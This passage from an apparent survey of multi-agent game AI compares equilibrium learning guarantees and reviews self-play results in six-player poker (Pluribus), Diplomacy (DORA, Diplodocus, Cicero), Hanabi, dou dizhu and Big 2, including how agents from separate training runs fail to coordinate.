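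Yorulmaz and Basar compare this result with the best known rates for other equilibria. The bound for correlated equilibrium has the same dependence on T, but it also grows with A^2.5, where A is the number of actions, while their bound grows only with (log A)². With 100 actions, these factors are 100,000 and about 21. For Nash equilibrium, their comparison table gives a rate only for two-player zero-sum games.

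These rates count iterations in which each player learns the exact expected payoff of every action against the others' current policies. A program that learns from sampled games also needs enough data. *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) mainly studies two-player zero-sum Markov games but also extends its method to more players and general payoffs. The number of samples needed then grows with the product of all players' numbers of actions, which is a million for six players with ten actions each. V-learning methods avoid this growth by having each player estimate only the values of states and of their own actions.

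Chen and Zhang found a similar contrast between the two equilibria when learning from a fixed set of recorded games, with one move per game and a penalty for leaving a reference policy. With n records, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n for a regularized Nash equilibrium, but only to 1/√n for a coarse correlated equilibrium. However, the Nash method assumes that a separate program can find an exact equilibrium of the estimated game, while the players can reach the coarse correlated equilibrium through simple updates that each makes separately. The bound for the Nash method contains the factor e^(ηm), where m is the number of players and 1/η is the strength of the penalty. With six players and η = 2, this factor is about 160,000.

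### Who supplies the shared signal

Players need a common source of randomness to play a coarse correlated equilibrium. In Yorulmaz and Basar's method, a random seed shared by all players determines which past iteration's policies they use. If each player draws an iteration separately, their play is no longer correlated and the guarantee no longer holds. In Battle of the Sexes, the average payoff then drops from 1.5 to 0.75.

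During training, the history of play serves as a shared signal, so the players don't need a separate one. Two learners can alternate between A and B because both remember the previous round. When each program plays strangers after training, it doesn't share that history with them.

Players can sometimes create a shared signal themselves. Copies of one program can agree on a random seed in advance, and players who meet repeatedly can take turns. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin showed in 2000 that, under standard assumptions, two players who can exchange messages before the game can use cryptography to replace a trusted mediator. In Diplomacy, a board game of alliances, players can negotiate before they move, but the rules of poker forbid secret coordination as collusion.

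A signal also works only if the other players follow it. If player one follows the coin in Battle of the Sexes while player two always chooses B, player one earns 0.5 points per game, less than the 2/3 that player one could guarantee without a signal.

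## Six-player poker, Diplomacy and other multiplayer tests, 2019 to 2026

With more than two players, or when interests partly agree, low exploitability doesn't guarantee good results, so researchers measure strength mainly through matches, whose outcomes depend on who else is playing. Self-play produced a poker program that beat professionals at a six-player table, but also a Diplomacy program that did badly among agents trained on human games. Researchers responded by keeping programs close to human habits.

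### Pluribus: six-player poker

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, which plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most common form of poker. Like Libratus, Pluribus uses CFR to compute a blueprint and then searches during play. It has no neural networks.

Brown and Sandholm aimed for a program that consistently beats people, including elite professionals, rather than one that plays a Nash equilibrium. They doubted that playing an equilibrium would be wise in a six-player game. Their example is the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players each pick a point on a ring and want to be as far as possible from everyone else. With three players, any three points spaced 120 degrees apart form an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If the players choose their equilibria independently and at random, the closest two end up 40 degrees apart on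 average.

Sampled CFR produced the blueprint, starting from random play and using no human games. To shrink the game, Pluribus uses only 1 to 14 bet sizes at each decision and treats similar hands alike. The computation took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, and would have cost about $144 on rented machines. With six players, CFR guarantees only that joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium.

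Pluribus follows the blueprint in the first of the four betting rounds, unless an opponent bets an unusual amount, and searches in the later rounds. Search based on public belief states needs more computation with every additional player. Pluribus instead lets each player choose among four ways of continuing from the point where the search stops looking ahead. They can follow the blueprint or a version of it that folds, calls or raises more often. This avoids the mistake that one-move search makes in rock-paper-scissors. If the opponent can switch to a policy that favors paper, always playing rock looks worse, and the search finds a more balanced mixture. Pluribus also works out what it would do with every hand it could hold, so that its bets don't give its cards away. Each search takes between 1 and 33 seconds on two ordinary processors.

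### The trials against professionals

In the main trial, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. The players kept the same aliases throughout, so they could study each other's habits and those of Pluribus. They shared $50,000 according to their results. Pluribus won an average of 48 mbb/g, with a standard error of 25, or $4.80 a hand with a big blind of $100. Brown and Sandholm consider this a very high win rate against such players.

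In the other trial, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus, which won an average of 32 mbb/g with a standard error of 15. Both averages include a correction that removes some of the luck of the cards.

The standard 95% interval for the main trial is wide, from about −1 to 97 mbb/g. Brown and Sandholm used a one-tailed test to check only whether Pluribus was profitable, and obtained a p-value of 0.028. They also note that people learned to beat the Dota 2 and StarCraft II programs with experience, so 12 days may not have been enough to find a weakness in Pluribus.

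The two trials measure different things. Five copies of one program share the same habits, so a person playing against them is the only one at the table who plays differently. In the main trial, a single copy of Pluribus played against five humans and still won. It also ignored some human customs. Professionals usually consider it a mistake to end one betting round with a call and open the next with a bet, but Pluribus does this far more often than they do.

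Six-player poker probably suits self-play because it is close to pure competition. Its rules forbid secret cooperation, and once only two players remain in a hand, whatever one wins from then on, the other loses. Players have little to coordinate, so a program loses little if its habits differ from those of the other players.

### Diplomacy: a game that requires allies

Diplomacy has seven players, who fight for control of Europe. A player who controls 18 of the map's 34 supply centers wins. On each turn, everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province needs support from another unit, which may belong to another player. According to *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), the game is designed so that nobody can win without help, so players must form alliances even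 though only one of them can win. Most AI research has used the "no-press" version, in which players can communicate only through their moves.

Many Diplomacy games end in a draw. A common rule then scores each player by squaring their number of supply centers and dividing by the sum of all the players' squares. If three players survive with 17, 10 and 7 centers, they score 66%, 23% and 11%. The seven scores add up to 100%, so a player who is as good as the others averages 14.3%.

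Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained a network called DipNet on more than 150,000 human games and then trained it further through self-play. Self-play made it stronger in games with other self-play agents but weaker in games with agents that imitated people.

### DORA: learning Diplomacy without human games

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, DORA, without any human games. Many turns allow more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders, so DORA uses two networks to narrow them down. A proposal network suggests plausible combinations for every player, and a value network estimates how well each player will do from a given position.

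On each turn, DORA takes its proposal network's most likely actions for every player and treats the turn as a one-move game whose payoffs are the value network's estimates of the resulting positions. DORA uses regret matching to find an approximate equilibrium of this game and plays it, apart from some random exploration. The value network then learns to predict the equilibrium payoffs, and the proposal network learns to suggest the equilibrium actions.

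The proposal network can miss good actions. Bakhtin and colleagues show a position in which France looks strong except against two of Austria's possible actions, and random sampling would find one of them about once in a million tries. DORA therefore borrows a step from double oracle. It takes good combinations of orders, picks a place on the map, and gives random new orders to the units around it. It adds the best variant to the small game if that variant does better than the equilibrium. In the two-player version of the game, this step raised DORA's Elo rating from 927 to 1,023, while trying completely random orders raised it only to 956.

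The two-player version, France against Austria, is a zero-sum game, in which a tabular form of the method provably converges to equilibrium. DORA played 26 games of this version against top players, who could practice against it beforehand as much as they liked. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side to play. Its overall average, corrected for luck, was 78%.

DORA was still easy to exploit. An opponent trained to beat it won 90.5% of games, or 85.8% when DORA also searched for new actions during play. So even in the two-player game, beating top players did not mean DORA was close to equilibrium.

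### The seven-player game: incompatible conventions

In Diplomacy, researchers place one agent among six copies of another and compare its average score with 14.3%, an equal share among seven players. Bakhtin and colleagues tested DORA against SearchBot, which learned from human games and looks one turn ahead. They also used DORA's learning method to train a third agent, starting from networks that imitated people and keeping the network that proposed moves in training games fixed. In the table, rows show the single agent and columns show the six copies.

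| Single agent | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-started agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-started agent | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA and SearchBot each scored below the 14.3% average in games with six copies of the other, so neither was simply stronger. The clearest evidence that outsiders do worse comes from two DORA agents that differed only in their random seeds. One scored 7.5% in games with six copies of the other, which scored 3.2% when the roles were reversed.

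Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to agents learning different equilibria. Two allies must agree on where to attack, which unit moves and which supports it, and the two orders must match exactly. Each consistent choice can be stable, as when both players choose A or both choose B in Battle of the Sexes. An agent that has learned a different choice from its allies wastes its own orders and theirs. Nobody has measured how close the seven-player policies are to any equilibrium, and regret matching does not guarantee one here. But the results show that each training run produced conventions, or shared habits of coordination, that outsiders could not use.

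The agent that started from human play did extremely well among SearchBots and badly among DORAs. It was trained with much the same learning rule as DORA, so its starting point seems to have determined which conventions it learned.

### piKL: a penalty for leaving human play

Starting from human play does not keep an agent there, because self-play can gradually change its habits. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, proposed piKL, which penalizes departures from human play throughout the search. Each player maximizes

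expected payoff − λ × KL(π, τ)

Here π is the player's policy, and τ, the anchor, is a network trained to predict what people do. R-NaD and magnetic mirror descent use similar penalties, but piKL keeps its anchor fixed because it contains information about how people coordinate.

After many iterations of the search, each action's probability is proportional to τ × e^(Q/λ), where τ is the probability that people choose the action and Q is its average payoff. Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and action B 10%, and the average payoff is 0.10 for A and 0.20 for B. With λ = 0.1, the player still chooses A 77% of the time. With λ = 0.01, the player almost always chooses B.

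In no-press Diplomacy, piKL predicted human actions as accurately as pure imitation and played much better. Search can even improve the predictions. In chess, a network that imitates players rated around 1,900 predicted 53.2% of their moves, and Jacob and colleagues raised this to 54.3% by adding search that stayed close to the network's policy.

### Diplodocus and its 200-game tournament

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) added piKL to DORA's training loop in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Their agent, Diplodocus, replaces the single λ with several, because some people play more by habit and others calculate more. During a search, it assumes that each player's λ could be anything from 0.0001 to 0.1. It uses 0.0001 for its own move, so it plays to win while expecting the others to behave roughly like people. On the first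 turn, it uses larger values so that its openings look more human.

Bakhtin and colleagues proved that this search has low regret with any number of players, measured on payoffs that include the penalty. Their proof that the policies themselves converge covers only two-player zero-sum games.

Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low differed in the values of λ used in training. When all seven players were randomly chosen agents, Diplodocus-High had an average score of 28% and Diplodocus-Low 29%. A retrained version of the agent that began with training on human games averaged 20%, and DORA averaged 13%.

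The tournament with people had 200 games and 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had one AI agent and six people, who knew that an AI was playing but not which player it was. Four agents played 50 games each, including BRBot, which had learned an approximate best response to the imitation network. The ranks in the table are among the 43 participants who played at least five games, and the margins are one standard error.

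| Player | Rank by Elo | Elo | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Highest-ranked human | 2 | 162 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

DORA, which had beaten top players in the two-player version, was about average here. It trailed Diplodocus-High by nearly three standard errors, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Bakhtin and colleagues say the results do not conclusively show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. BRBot did well without calculating an equilibrium, which suggests that much of the improvement over DORA comes from knowing how people play.

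Three expert players also judged the agents' moves without knowing which agent had made them. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and said they would most like to cooperate with one of its two versions.

### Cicero: Diplomacy with negotiation

In the full game of Diplomacy, players negotiate between turns. A program trained only against itself would have no reason to develop English, so human data is necessary just to take part. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented Cicero, which combines a language model with planning and reinforcement learning. Cicero infers from its conversations what the other players believe and intend, then plans its moves and writes messages that support the plan. The planning also uses piKL, with an anchor that takes the conversation into account.

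Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league, where it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The seven players' scores in each game add up to 100%, so Cicero must have averaged more than 25%. These results measure how well it worked with and against the people in that league. A group of experts who knew its habits might have done better against it.

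### Hanabi: perfect teamwork among copies

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, all players share one score of up to 25. Sokota and colleagues used the method behind Ataraxos, their Stratego program, to build agents for two to five players, and tested each version over 10,000 games. When every player used search, the average scores were 24.65 with two players, 24.86 with three, 24.85 with four and 24.41 with five. The teams reached a perfect 25 in 78%, 90%, 88% and 58% of games, respectively. All four results beat the previous best programs.

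Every team consisted of copies that had learned the same conventions, so these scores do not measure how well the agents would play with a stranger. Earlier researchers found that Hanabi agents trained by ordinary self-play do badly with people. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) takes the same approach as Diplodocus. It uses piKL with several values of λ to model people of different skill levels, then trains a best response to those models. That response must also stay close to a fixed policy that imitates human play, which keeps it from drifting away from human conventions.

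### Dou dizhu: cooperation against a common opponent

Dou dizhu is a Chinese card game in which one player, the landlord, plays against two peasants. The peasants win or lose together but cannot see each other's cards. Researchers compare two programs by having one play the landlord and the other play both peasants, then swapping the roles and replaying the same deals.

Fan and Farina's VRPO policy gained an average of 0.152 points per deal against PerfectDou, the previous best program, and 0.286 against the older DouZero, over 100,000 deals. It trained for about 55 hours on four graphics processors and overtook PerfectDou with about 40% of the experience PerfectDou had needed. Sokota and colleagues added search to a network with the same scores, which raised the average gain to 0.199 against PerfectDou and 0.350 against DouZero, over 10,000 deals. The increase against PerfectDou is about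 three standard errors. In a direct match, the version with search beat the network alone by 0.107 points per deal.

Fan and Farina measured exploitability only in two-player games. In dou dizhu, even an exploitability of zero would not show how well a peasant would cooperate with a partner controlled by another program.

### Big 2: four players on a laptop

In the card game Big 2, four players start with 13 cards each and try to be the first to get rid of them. The winner scores one point for every card the others still hold, and each loser loses a point for every card left in their hand. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, trained agents with four algorithms for 320,000 games each, which took 7 to 13 hours on a laptop. Each agent then played 1,000 games against three copies of a fixed opponent, so an equally strong agent would win 25%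 of them.

The opponents were a random player that picks any legal move, a "greedy" player that always plays the weakest legal combination, and a "smart" player that follows more careful rules, such as saving strong combinations. PPO without an entropy bonus won 85.4% of games against the random player, 58.2% against the greedy player and 37.1% against the smart player. The best action-value method, which learned from complete game results, won 80.5%, 50.2% and 32.5%.

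PPO improved to 90.1%, 64.8% and 43.5% with an entropy coefficient of 0.05, and improved less with 0.10. Both coefficients are in the range that worked best in the 2025 comparison of two-player games.

Patwa also varied the training opponents. An agent trained against its current policy won 43.5% of its games against the smart player, compared with 40.6% for one trained partly against earlier saved policies. With 1,000 games per test, the three-point gap could easily be chance. An agent trained only against the smart player won 37.8% of its games against it. The best response to the smart player must do at least as well as the self-play agent, so this training had not found it. Patwa suggests that the fixed opponent always led games into the same few kinds of positions.

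Each result comes from a single training run, and all the opponents follow simple rules. The win rates show that the agents learned generally useful behavior through self-play, but they do not show how the agents would perform against people or agents from other training runs.

### Two readings of the evidence

Some researchers conclude that self-play is often strong in practice when players mostly compete, even without a theoretical guarantee. Pluribus is the best evidence because it won as the only program among professionals who had not learned the game from it. Brown and Sandholm similarly conclude from its results that self-play with search can produce superhuman policies in a wider class of games than the theory covers. Dou dizhu fits this view because its two sides are pure opponents and each program controlled a whole side. On this view, Diplomacy is different because its rules force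 players to cooperate with rivals.

The other reading is that a self-play program succeeds only when the other players' habits happen to be compatible with its own. On this reading, poker looks easy because professionals don't coordinate against a particular player, not because the program is safe against any five opponents. In three-player coin games, two opponents with the same habit can make an equilibrium player lose. The habits of the 13 professionals in the Pluribus trials did not have this effect, but those of other groups might.

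Diplomacy supports both readings, since it involves more cooperation than poker and its agents also failed among unfamiliar players. The two DORA runs suggest a test that could separate the readings, which is to train the same program twice and place one copy from the first run among copies from the second. In six-player poker, the lone copy should roughly break even if competition is what makes self-play work, but lose even there if shared habits matter. The Pluribus trials did not include this test, and Patwa lists matches between separately trained agents as future work for Big 2. The equivalent in dou dizhu would be to pair peasants from two different programs.
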